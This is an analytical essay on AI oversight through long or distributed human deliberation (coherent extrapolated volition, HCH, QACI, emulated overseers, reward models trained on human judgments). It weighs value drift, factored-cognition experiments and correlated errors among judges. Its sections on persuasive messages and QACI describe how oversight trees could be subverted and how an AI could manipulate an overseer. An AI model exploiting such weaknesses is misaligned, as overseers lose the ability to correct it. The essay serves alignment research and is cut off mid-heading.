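Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that people shared. For example, someone who wants revenge on a neighbour might lose that wish if they learned that the neighbour was innocent, so the AI would act on what they would want once they knew.

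In this proposal, the AI would do the deliberating by predicting how people's wishes would develop. Yudkowsky did not want it to create conscious people while doing so, so no one would have to live through centuries of thought. The prediction would start from humanity as a whole instead of one chosen person and would include people's influence on one another, so it resembles a society more than a single long-lived mind. But it would start with the people alive at the time, and it isn't obvious whether it should include the new generations that would have been born into a real society.

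Fatigue doesn't affect a prediction of what someone would conclude, but the AI making it still needs a standard for which changes in that person count as improvements. Thinking for longer might make someone wiser or more obsessive, and the AI would need to leave out the obsession. In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem for theories that define what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of them would advise. People's outlooks change over time, so even an ideal adviser might give different advice at different stages. The answer that coherent extrapolated volition produces could therefore depend on where the AI stopped extrapolating. The AI would also need to find enough agreement among billions of people to act on.

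### What the proposals assume

| Proposal | Stamina | Sanity | Stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's indirect normativity | One person can think until their views settle, or fresh copies can continue the work | The person copes with an artificial environment and notices problems in time | Views settle, and where they settle is better than where they started |
| Emulated researchers | Emulations can learn and do good research for subjective decades | Other emulations and simulated surroundings provide enough company and stimulation | The researchers still want to help people outside when they finish |
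| Wyeth's imitations of people | Very little for a 20-second run, but decades or more if the imitations govern themselves | The imitations stay human-like in situations that the originals never faced | The originals would accept the changes, or other emulations can restrain those who go wrong |
| The long reflection | No individual needs more than an ordinary working life, but institutions must last for centuries or longer | Society can recover from shared delusions | Values change mainly for good reasons as generations pass |
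| Coherent extrapolated volition | None, if the AI can predict the result without running minds | The AI can tell wiser thinking from obsession or breakdown | People's improved wishes overlap, and the result doesn't depend much on when the AI stops |

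## Can evidence from months and years be extended to subjective centuries?

Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, lived longer than anyone else on record. Any claim about how a mind would judge after 500 or 10,000 years is therefore an extrapolation, and the best basis for it is research that tested the same people decades apart.

### How much people change over a lifetime

Researchers often report rank-order stability, a correlation that measures how well people keep their places relative to one another. If it is 1, everyone keeps the same rank, so the most cautious person at 30 is still the most cautious at 60. Earlier scores don't predict later ones when the correlation is 0. The correlation can be high even if everyone has changed, for example if they all became more lenient by the same amount.

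| People and trait | Interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, personality | About 3 years | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| Medical students, personality | About 6 years | 0.56 |
| American adults, personality | About 10 years | 0.52 |
| Scots, reasoning (from age 11) | 66 years | 0.63 |
| Scots, reasoning (from age 11) | 79 years | 0.54 |
| Scots, dependability (from age 14) | 63 years | No significant stability |

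The reasoning figures come from Ian Deary and colleagues, who retested people in old age with the same intelligence test they had taken at school in 1932. Those who had reasoned well for their age as children mostly still did at 90.

Personality seems less stable. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, began with teachers' ratings of 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves, and a combined score for dependability showed no significant link with the teachers' ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of rater, and when Harris and colleagues allowed for that, they found that steadiness of mood had lasted.

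*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports correlations between students' trait scores of 0.68 and 0.69 over two three-year periods, and 0.56 over the full six years. If the changes in students' rank order had been independent in each period, the six-year correlation should have been about 0.68 × 0.69 = 0.47. One explanation for the higher figure is measurement error in the questionnaires, which lowers every correlation and is counted twice when two correlations are multiplied. Another is that people's traits shift temporarily and then return towards a stable level. A mind with such a stable level might stay recognisable for centuries, but the questionnaires can't show whether it exists.

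Average personality traits also change with age. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. At 90, people were on average 0.78 standard deviations less extraverted and 0.48 standard deviations more conscientious than at 15. The average for each of the five main personality traits changed by about 0.02 standard deviations per year of age.

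Personality scores are an imperfect guide to values. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports stability coefficients of 0.73 to 0.80 for adults' personalities but concludes that political attitudes develop separately, so a person could keep the same temperament and still come to vote differently. Some of the longest-running evidence on political values comes from Bennington, an American women's college where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb saw students from conservative families become more liberal in the 1930s. Most were still liberal when researchers interviewed them in 1960 and 1984. Newcomb thought that friends and husbands with similar views had helped. If he was right, the women's values lasted partly because of the people they chose to spend time with, and an emulation might not have that choice.

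### People expect to change less than they do

Someone who agrees to put an emulation of themselves in charge is predicting their own future values. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people make such predictions badly. In the study, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success, and then rated them again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the previous one. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50.

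Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the comparison relied on people's memories of themselves. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions might be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality, because another survey had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, stability was 0.52 when measured directly, 0.51 when estimated from people's memories, and 0.65 when estimated from their predictions. The memories were therefore about right, and the predictions overestimated stability. Nobody made the same check for values.

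The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had a different objection, which the science writer David Berreby reported. Suppose each of five preferences, such as a favourite food or hobby, has a 30% chance of changing in ten years. A good forecaster would predict "no change" for each one, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. This weakens the study's results on preferences. But the researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained.

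### Is it ageing or experience?

Everyone who has lived for 80 years also has an 80-year-old brain, so human data mix the effects of long experience and biological ageing, which an emulation could separate. Lemire (2015) points out in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* that ageing brains lose neurons, become inflamed and suffer from falling hormone levels, and that about a third of people who reach 90 have dementia. Software has none of these problems, so an emulation of a healthy 40-year-old could in principle keep a 40-year-old's brain forever, unless its makers chose to simulate ageing.

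The emulation would still accumulate experience. It would form habits, specialise, fall out with colleagues and build new beliefs on old ones. Even if its brain stayed healthy, these changes might eventually leave it hardly able to consider a new idea.

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific theories win because their opponents eventually die. If he was right, older scientists may resist new theories because their brains are slower or because they have spent decades building on the old ones. But he may have overstated the effect, since Hull, Tessner and Diamond found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in British scientists' acceptance of Darwin's theory of evolution.

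Artificial neural networks provide a cleaner test of whether experience alone reduces flexibility, because they don't age. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported that networks trained on one task after another gradually lost their ability to learn. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on. Its accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The researchers prevented the loss by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units. Brains are far more complicated, so neither the loss nor the remedy necessarily carries over to an emulation.

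### Hanson's subjective century

The economist Robin Hanson, who objected to the long reflection, also made the best-known estimate of how long an emulation could usefully work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy in which emulations do nearly all jobs, and argues that they would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he puts the limit at "perhaps a subjective century".

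Hanson argues that brains are like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, in that the better they fit one environment, the harder they are to refit for another. He mainly compares them to large software programs, where each patch makes the next one harder until the owner eventually replaces the whole program. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, Hanson expects emulated minds to deteriorate similarly, with new skills becoming harder to learn as experiences accumulate. He argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that brains should deteriorate more slowly than artificial software because they are better integrated. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still maintains that large programs inevitably rot.

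Hanson's limit concerns competition for jobs. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he explains that older minds would become too fragile to compete with younger workers. A 150-year-old emulation might be sane but slower to learn than a 50-year-old copy. An overseer doesn't have to outcompete younger workers, so it could perhaps keep working for longer. But it would have to understand new AI systems as they appeared. In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles about once a month, which is roughly a subjective century for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, so there would be a great deal to learn.

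Lemire thinks the software comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Programmers have been changing the Linux operating system since the early 1990s. By 2015 more than 14,000 of them had contributed, and Linux had become far more flexible than the original version. If changes caused ageing, heavily modified programs should be in the worst condition, but Lemire believes they are often in the best. He also complains that Hanson offers no mechanism for such ageing.

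Linux is a good counterexample to the claim that all software must rot, but thousands of outsiders test it, throw out bad parts and rewrite others. A mind lacks that help, and a long-lived emulation would probably need something like it. Linux is also not a typical old program, since plenty of others that nobody could fix have disappeared.

Rafal Smigrodzki suggested such maintenance in an email exchange with Hanson, arguing that an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and discard the clutter. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that engineers already try to rejuvenate old software this way, with limited success, and that nobody knows whether brains are any easier to take apart. For an overseer, deciding what counts as clutter is a further problem. A bitter memory of trusting the wrong AI system might make the emulation inflexible, but it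 might also be why the emulation is good at its job.

Hanson is probably right that experience can make a mind less flexible even without ageing. The figure of a century has much less support. It is close to a human lifespan, and we have no evidence about what happens beyond that. Hanson is modest about his book's forecasts. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes him as expecting them to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions are correct, and for at least 10% overall, allowing for the chance that they are wrong.

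### Three models of 10,000 years

Suppose we could score an overseer's caution in standard deviations (the typical spread between people), with 0 as their starting level. Three simple models show how much an extrapolation depends on its assumptions.

In a random walk, the score moves by a typical 0.05 each year, up or down at random, and nothing pulls it back. Some of the steps cancel out, so the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of years, t:

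typical drift = 0.05 × √t

The second model has the same random steps, but each year the overseer also corrects 5% of the deviation so far. Colleagues might point out that they have become too strict, for example. The drift grows until the corrections balance the new steps:

long-run drift = 0.05 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.16

The third model leaves out drift. The overseer judges exactly as before until an irreversible breakdown, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year:

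chance of no breakdown = 0.999ᵗ

| Years | Random walk: typical drift | 5% correction: typical drift | Chance of no breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.005% |

After ten years, all three overseers look fine. After 10,000 years, the first has typically drifted by 5 standard deviations, the second is almost unchanged, and the third has almost certainly broken down. If caution follows a normal curve, an average person who drifted 5 standard deviations towards caution would be more cautious than all but about one in 3.5 million people.

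The yearly step of 0.05 is an illustration, and people probably change faster than that. The shifts of 0.02 that Wright and colleagues found are changes in averages, where individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the true ten-year correlation for a trait is 0.8 after removing test error, the typical person moves by about 0.63 standard deviations in a decade. If that movement is a random walk, the yearly step is 0.2, and the typical person ends up about 20 standard deviations from where they started after 10,000 years.

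However, people can't be drifting entirely freely at that rate. If they were, 70-year-olds would differ from one another about 70% more than 20-year-olds do, and surveys show nothing like that. Something probably pulls people back, perhaps partly their families, employers and friends. An emulation that deliberated alone would lose this correction. Studies of confined crews can't show whether that loss matters, because the crews had each other and mission control.

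Detecting the pull directly would take either a very large study or a very long one. If a personality test has a typical error of half a standard deviation, and researchers know this error exactly, they would have to test about 58,000 people twice, ten years apart, to have an 80% chance of telling the random walk from the 5% correction. With 50 years between tests, about 500 people would be enough, so a correction this strong is detectable within a human lifetime.

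A weak correction is harder to detect. If people corrected only 0.5% of their deviation each year, the typical drift after 50 years would be 0.31, compared with 0.35 without correction, and researchers would need to follow roughly 8,500 people for all 50 years to detect the difference. After 10,000 years, the typical drift would be 0.5 with the correction and 5 without it. Whether an overseer stays much the same or becomes unrecognisable could therefore depend on an effect too small to detect in most studies of human lives.

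Breakdown is also difficult to study because small yearly risks take thousands of person-years to rule out. The six men of Mars-500 spent a total of about 8.5 person-years in confinement, and none had an irreversible breakdown. That record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 30%. To rule out a risk of 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 person-years without a breakdown. They could watch 3,000 people for a year, but the result would extend to subjective centuries only if the risk in a mind's 4,000th year is the same as in its 40th. The risk could easily rise as experience accumulates, or fall once the fragile minds have failed.

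In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, the writer Eli Dourado expects trouble much sooner. He argues that humans are Stone Age apes who already fit badly into modern life, and that an emulation without a body would fit even worse. On that view, the surroundings matter more than the number of years, and a breakdown might come in the first decade. An early breakdown would at least be easier to discover, and people could restart the emulation from a saved copy.

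### Would longer reflection reach one answer?

These models treat movement away from the starting point as a loss. That assumption doesn't suit deliberation about values that may be wrong, since the purpose of thinking for centuries is to reach better ones. A defender of long deliberation might say that the drift is harmless if every careful thinker eventually reaches the same conclusions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, perhaps after learning all the facts and thinking for as long as they liked. He doubts that we could check whether the idealised person had kept the original person's values. Engineers could make an imaginary paperclip-making robot smarter and check that its goal was still there, because the goal could be written in one part of its program. Human desires, habits and principles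 are tangled together and often conflict, so there is nothing fixed to compare the idealised person's values with.

The order of experiences may then decide the result. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love might build a philosophy around self-control, while someone who falls in love first might build one around attachment. Both could then read every book and still disagree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some small-scale evidence for this in 2012. The order in which professional philosophers saw moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, and even which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Those sessions were short, though, and a person with centuries could revisit the cases in every order.

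Carlsmith also asks how we would tell insight from corruption. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it may call the change brainwashing, but those it has converted will call it an awakening. We could check who was right against an independent fact about what to value, but the view he is examining denies that any such fact exists.

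We could try to settle such disputes by choosing the best method of reflection, and Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so:

- **Use a neutral standard, such as full information.** Facts can correct a mistake about what a policy will do, but they don't say how to weigh loyalty against fairness. Any rule for doing that already contains a value judgment.
- **Use the method the person favours now.** People are often torn between methods, and their present choice could itself be a mistake.
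- **Use the method the idealised person would favour.** This is circular, because we need a method to produce that person. Nearly any process could pass the test, including brainwashing that left its victim grateful for it.

Adding more checks doesn't help, because we can always ask for more. If ten copies of a person think for 1,000 years, we can ask why there weren't 100, or why nobody checked the checkers. Carlsmith concludes that people eventually have to choose for themselves which of their possible future selves to trust. He would treat these selves as advisers, and he expects to trust them less as they become harder to understand.

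The best reply is that reflection can be useful without producing a single answer, just as most concepts are useful despite having unclear boundaries. Carlsmith grants much of this. His possible selves might disagree about the ideal world, but hardly any of them would want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium. If people reject a plan from nearly every starting point and after hearing the arguments in nearly any order, that is a good reason to reject it.

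This reply works well for an overseer whose main power is to veto proposals. Several emulations could study the same proposal separately, reading the arguments in different orders, and block it if most of them found it terrible. The reply is much weaker for Christiano's indirect normativity, in which the virtual person's final answer becomes the AI's goal. Someone has to pick one of the endpoints, and the others may be just as well reasoned.

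The reply is also more attractive to people who are unsure of their values. Someone with no firm view about what a good future looks like has little to lose by deferring to the result of a long reflection. But someone already convinced that cruelty to animals is wrong could lose something they care about, and they would have to decide whether to take that risk before anyone knew the result.

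## Can many short deliberations replace one long one?

A person who thinks for one day and then stops has no time to become exhausted or lonely, or to drift very far. Several proposals therefore replace one long stretch of thinking with many short ones, each done by someone who starts fresh. Ten thousand years of work would take about 3.65 million one-day stretches, and nobody would experience more than one.

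Many short deliberations can replace one long one only if people can split a hard problem into pieces that someone can finish in a day while knowing little about the rest. Researchers call this approach factored cognition.

### HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, in an endless tree. Christiano called this HCH and offered it as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". He said the definition had plenty of problems, but he knew of nothing better.

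Rafael Harth, who has written at length about factored cognition, noted in the comments that HCH is really a family of schemes with two parameters:

HCH(h, t)

Here h is the person and t is the time each copy has to think. Time a copy spends waiting for an answer doesn't count toward t.

Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide whether to let an AI agent order a hospital's drugs. He can't read all the records in that time, so he asks three questions. How often did the agent order a wrong dose in tests? Would anyone catch a wrong order before it reached a patient? Could an outsider trick the agent?

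The copy who gets the question about catching wrong orders also has an hour. It asks one new copy who checks orders during the day and another who checks them at night. The first reports that a pharmacist checks every daytime order, and the second finds that nobody checks them overnight. The copy who asked them answers "only during the day", and after getting his other answers, Hugh approves the agent for daytime use. He never saw the staff rota, and the copy who read it didn't know the decision was about AI.

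If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, the tree would grow forever and no question would be answered. The usual remedy is for each copy of Hugh to answer what it can and pass on only smaller questions.

A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could achieve if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could also point to other copies. He added that most people weren't so optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

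### QACI

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), links the short stretches in a chain and needs only one real day of human work.

1. A computer generates a large random file, called the question, and shows it to Cindy.
2. Cindy thinks for a day and sends back a file, called the answer.
3. The AI, which has done nothing until then, starts running. Its goal depends on what Cindy would have answered if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to say what the AI's goal should be.
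4. The hypothetical Cindy doesn't have to finish the job. She can ask for her notes to become the question on another hypothetical day, when another Cindy reads them and carries on. The chain ends when one of them declares a final answer.

The random file is so unusual that it identifies that one day in the whole history of the world, but the AI learns nothing about Cindy from it. That day is already over when the AI starts, so the AI can't manipulate the real Cindy to get an easier goal.

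### Spurs and saved copies

Hanson told MIT IDE that in the economy he imagines, most emulations are "spurs", which work for a few hours and then end or retire. A spur is a copy that starts with all of its original's memories, so nobody has to brief it. But it also inherits the original's tiredness and any drift in the original's standards.

Engineers could avoid this by restarting the same well-rested saved copy every day, but the copy would know nothing about what had happened since they saved it. If each day's work added one minute of essential reading, the reading would fill an eight-hour day after 480 days.

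| Scheme | What a fresh copy starts with | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | The person's memories and one question | An answer, to the copy that asked |
| QACI | Cindy's memories up to the real day, and a file of up to a gigabyte | New notes for another hypothetical day, or a final answer |
| Hanson's spurs | Everything the original remembers at the moment of copying | A finished piece of work |
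| A saved copy restarted daily | Memories up to the day of saving, and the notes so far | Longer notes |

### Solving puzzles in ten-minute turns

Nobody can copy a person, so experimenters have used groups of different people who each know little about the whole problem. In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber led one test with 103 volunteer programmers, who worked on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared notes document to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

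The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One person might have solved many of the puzzles with that much time for each. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

One player later recalled that the best turns began with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times the notes ran to ten pages, and reading them used up the whole turn.

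The experiment shows that catching up can quickly use up a short turn. But it doesn't rule out the method, because the players had hardly practised, some puzzles got very little time, and Goldhaber's team didn't have a matched group solve the same puzzles alone.

### Judging a film review from fragments

The research organisation Ought (2020) tried an easier task, in which people only had to check an argument that someone else had divided up. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim failed if a judge thought any step probably didn't hold.

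Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared three versions of each argument.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

People who each saw only a fragment could therefore detect some bad arguments. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, picking the best one for each column. Under another plausible rule, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed, even with the fullest arguments. The results also don't show that the extra layer of smaller claims helped.

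Some of the failures came from context that wouldn't fit into a quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the people in the film "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters.

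Larger trees would hold more context, but they would also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges correctly accept each valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps passes only 4% of the time. Ought wanted to build much deeper trees, which would require judges to be far more accurate on each step.

### A million steps without a mistake

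A language model's work is easier to divide into short sessions than a person's, because the model starts afresh in each new session. EleutherAI, a research group, found early on that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic only when it worked in small steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in 100 moves would probably fail very early, so Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate session that saw only what it needed for that move. They repeated each move in new sessions until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, then

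chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When p is 0.99 and k is 3, the system makes about one mistake in 970,000 moves, which gives it a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%. The real system made all its moves correctly, using fairly small models.

This is impressive evidence about following a known procedure. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already divided the task into steps. They describe finding good divisions automatically as an open question, and in deliberation, finding the right questions may be most of the work.

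*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares nine models, from one small enough to run locally to a leading commercial one. They scored identically on the tasks that the researchers had broken into parts, but their scores differed on the one task that didn't break into parts. Deciding whether to release a powerful AI system is probably more like that last task.

Fresh starts do help models focus. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on the same problems alone, alongside an unrelated problem, after a long irrelevant text, and later in a conversation. The added context shortened their reasoning. A new session removes that distraction, but it also removes anything useful in the earlier conversation.

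### What notes leave out

Harth later gave two reasons why HCH might never match one person thinking for a very long time. Copies have to put whatever they learn into words, so a copy can't pass on a skill that takes hundreds of examples to develop. A copy may also find something important but leave it out of its answer because it doesn't know the wider problem.

Harth's other reason concerns how people make progress. They ask a question, learn something from the answer, and ask a better question, but a copy with an hour can do this only a few times. In Harth's simple model, each answer adds a fraction c of what the thinker already understands:

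progress after n questions = (1 + c)ⁿ

Suppose a copy can ask 20 questions, each answered by a whole subtree, and each answer increases its progress by 50%. The 20 answers together multiply its progress by about 3,300. A person working alone might spend a minute on each question and gain only 0.05%. That person would overtake the copy after about 16,000 questions, or 34 working days, and could then keep going.

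The numbers are invented. A copy can also ask other copies which questions to ask, but Harth answers that choosing the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. An engineer made a similar point from his own work, where a problem with a laser sometimes needed a change to an algorithm. He thought that only someone who had most of the project in mind would notice.

Starting with an expert would help, since every copy would already have that person's skills. But this works only for skills that somebody has when the engineers make the copy, and understanding a new kind of AI system may require skills that nobody has yet.

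### Is HCH a bureaucracy?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" in a deliberately one-sided essay. In his experience, most people in bureaucracies honestly try to help, and he thinks bureaucracies fail mainly because good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. A manager can explain a whole project to a team and still find that the team has built the wrong thing.

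Wei Dai replied that real employees have different interests and cost a lot, while copies of one person would have the same values and cost little. Economic theories mostly attribute organisations' inefficiency to conflicts of interest, so HCH might avoid much of it. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was competing for credit.

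Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could safely do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house a fee for any infection risk they took, and most of the negotiation stopped. The residents trusted one another throughout, but negotiating had been hard because they didn't know how much each activity mattered to the others.

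Joe Collman, another researcher, thought a tree could overcome many of these problems by spending over 99% of its effort on checking. Hugh could send the original question to many teams, and other teams could criticise their work, much as scientists do. Wentworth replied that Hugh can't delegate everything, because if he can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, he probably can't tell who could do it for him.

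Collman's suggestion is good when answers are easy to check. Hugh can trust a mathematical proof from a copy he knows nothing about if a computer verifies every line. But when he asks whether an AI system that seems honest really is, extra teams may give him more opinions but no way to choose between them.

### "A human thinking 10,000 years"

People who discuss HCH often treat it as equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. In 2021 Wentworth asked where this idea came from, since nobody in the tree thinks for long. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Someone with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood, while someone with many copies of themselves could send each copy to check one feature of one neighbourhood and pass the results up. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems can be divided.

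Christiano said that the comparison was what he had in mind "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. He thought it wasn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" meant, and that HCH was a way of making the phrase precise. He wrote that people tend to presume the long-lived human would stay aligned, but that alignment isn't automatic for HCH or for a human who really lived for 10,000 years.

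Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the discussion, said the comparison didn't have to be literally true. Safety would require a large team of copies without expertise to be as capable as an expert, which is a more modest claim that people can test.

Collman defended HCH against the comparison with bureaucracies but thought it was badly suited to the long reflection, because the thinkers would probably have to change a lot along the way. A person might revise their view of grief or loyalty only after living with a new idea for years. A copy with one day can't go through such a change, even if it can read about one. HCH is therefore better suited to an overseer whose standards are meant to stay fixed than to someone trying to find out which standards are right.

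### Persuasive messages

A copy that starts fresh can still receive bad ideas from other copies. Wentworth imagines a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the copy above passes it on. In the tree with 1.1 billion copies, if one in 10,000 did this, they would send about 110,000 such messages. Few would get far, but those that did would be the most persuasive, whether or not they were true.

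The tree can fail even if nobody in it means harm. Collman pointed out that an altruistic copy might neglect a dull question because it thinks some other information would do the world more good. The commenter cousin_it worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition of HCH can allow bad solutions if the questions don't get smaller, and said that someone would have to rule them out.

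A chain of short deliberations is also fragile because everything passes through every handover. A century of one-day stretches needs about 36,500 handovers. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding an error that no later copy corrected, the chance of at least one such error would be 97%.

Critics of QACI suggested several ways this could happen. A hypothetical Cindy might spill coffee on her keyboard and send nonsense that the AI treats as a command. Someone in her hypothetical world might also build a dangerous AI, which could then write the answer itself. Leake proposed giving 1,000 Cindys slightly different versions of each question and filtering out garbled replies, which should handle accidents like the coffee spill. A strange idea could also spread among the Cindys, and Leake's only answer to this was that it seemed unlikely.

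### Voting among copies

Suppose three judges each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges each make mistakes 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the judges are copies who always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge. Copies of a person would probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Adding more copies can't remove the errors they share, just as adding more judges can't correct for drift when they all drift together.

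*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N judges are each right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.2, the average of 1,000 judgments has about the same variance as the average of five independent ones, and adding more judges hardly reduces it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that voting has no benefit when models are perfectly correlated.

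Copies of one person have more in common than different AI models do, and even different models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

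Choosing more varied judges helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more diverse groups of models gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks than equally capable but less diverse groups. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. A tree of several different people should likewise have fewer shared mistakes than one built only from Hugh.

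### When the notes drift

An overseer restarted every morning from the same saved copy never gets tired, but its standards can still shift if it reads past decisions before making new ones. Each copy might approve a request slightly riskier than the last one approved, much as NASA's engineers gradually accepted more damage to seals. After 500 restarts, a copy could approve requests that the first would have refused, even though both started with the same values.

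Saved copies do make this kind of drift easier to detect. An organisation could give today's request to one copy that has read the notes and another that has read only the original policy. A restarted copy can't remember old cases as a human reviewer might, so if repeated runs with and without the notes give consistently different verdicts, the notes are responsible. People can then look for the entry that changed the result, but they would still have to decide whether it improved the copies' judgment or made it worse.

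The comparison can't reveal a bias that was already there when the engineers saved the copy, because both copies would have it.

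## Are AI overseers trained on human judgment steadier than people?

Nobody can make an emulation of a person yet, but companies already train AI models on people's decisions and use them as overseers. These models don't need sleep or companionship and can check thousands of requests an hour, but they may also have learned the mistakes of the people who trained them.

### How a model learns to judge

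The most common method uses preference labels. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts those choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Developers can train another AI system to earn high scores, or use the reward model itself as an overseer.

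A company can also give a language model written principles, such as "never send customer data outside the company", and ask it whether each request complies. Or it can use graded examples, past cases with verdicts that people have approved. Many systems combine these methods.

Each method can pass on human failings. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, even when the information is no better. They may also give too much weight to the start of an answer, or find a quick reply more reliable. A reward model learns to predict what people chose, including choices they made for bad reasons. If the people were tired when they made those choices, the model will judge as they did, even on its first request.

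Labels also record what people thought before they knew how things would turn out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot answers during everyday use and again about 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations that were rated both times, and it fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot described, then found out it had been repealed. Most training data contain only the first rating, though eight people are too few to establish how often trust changes later.

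### When the labellers' standards change

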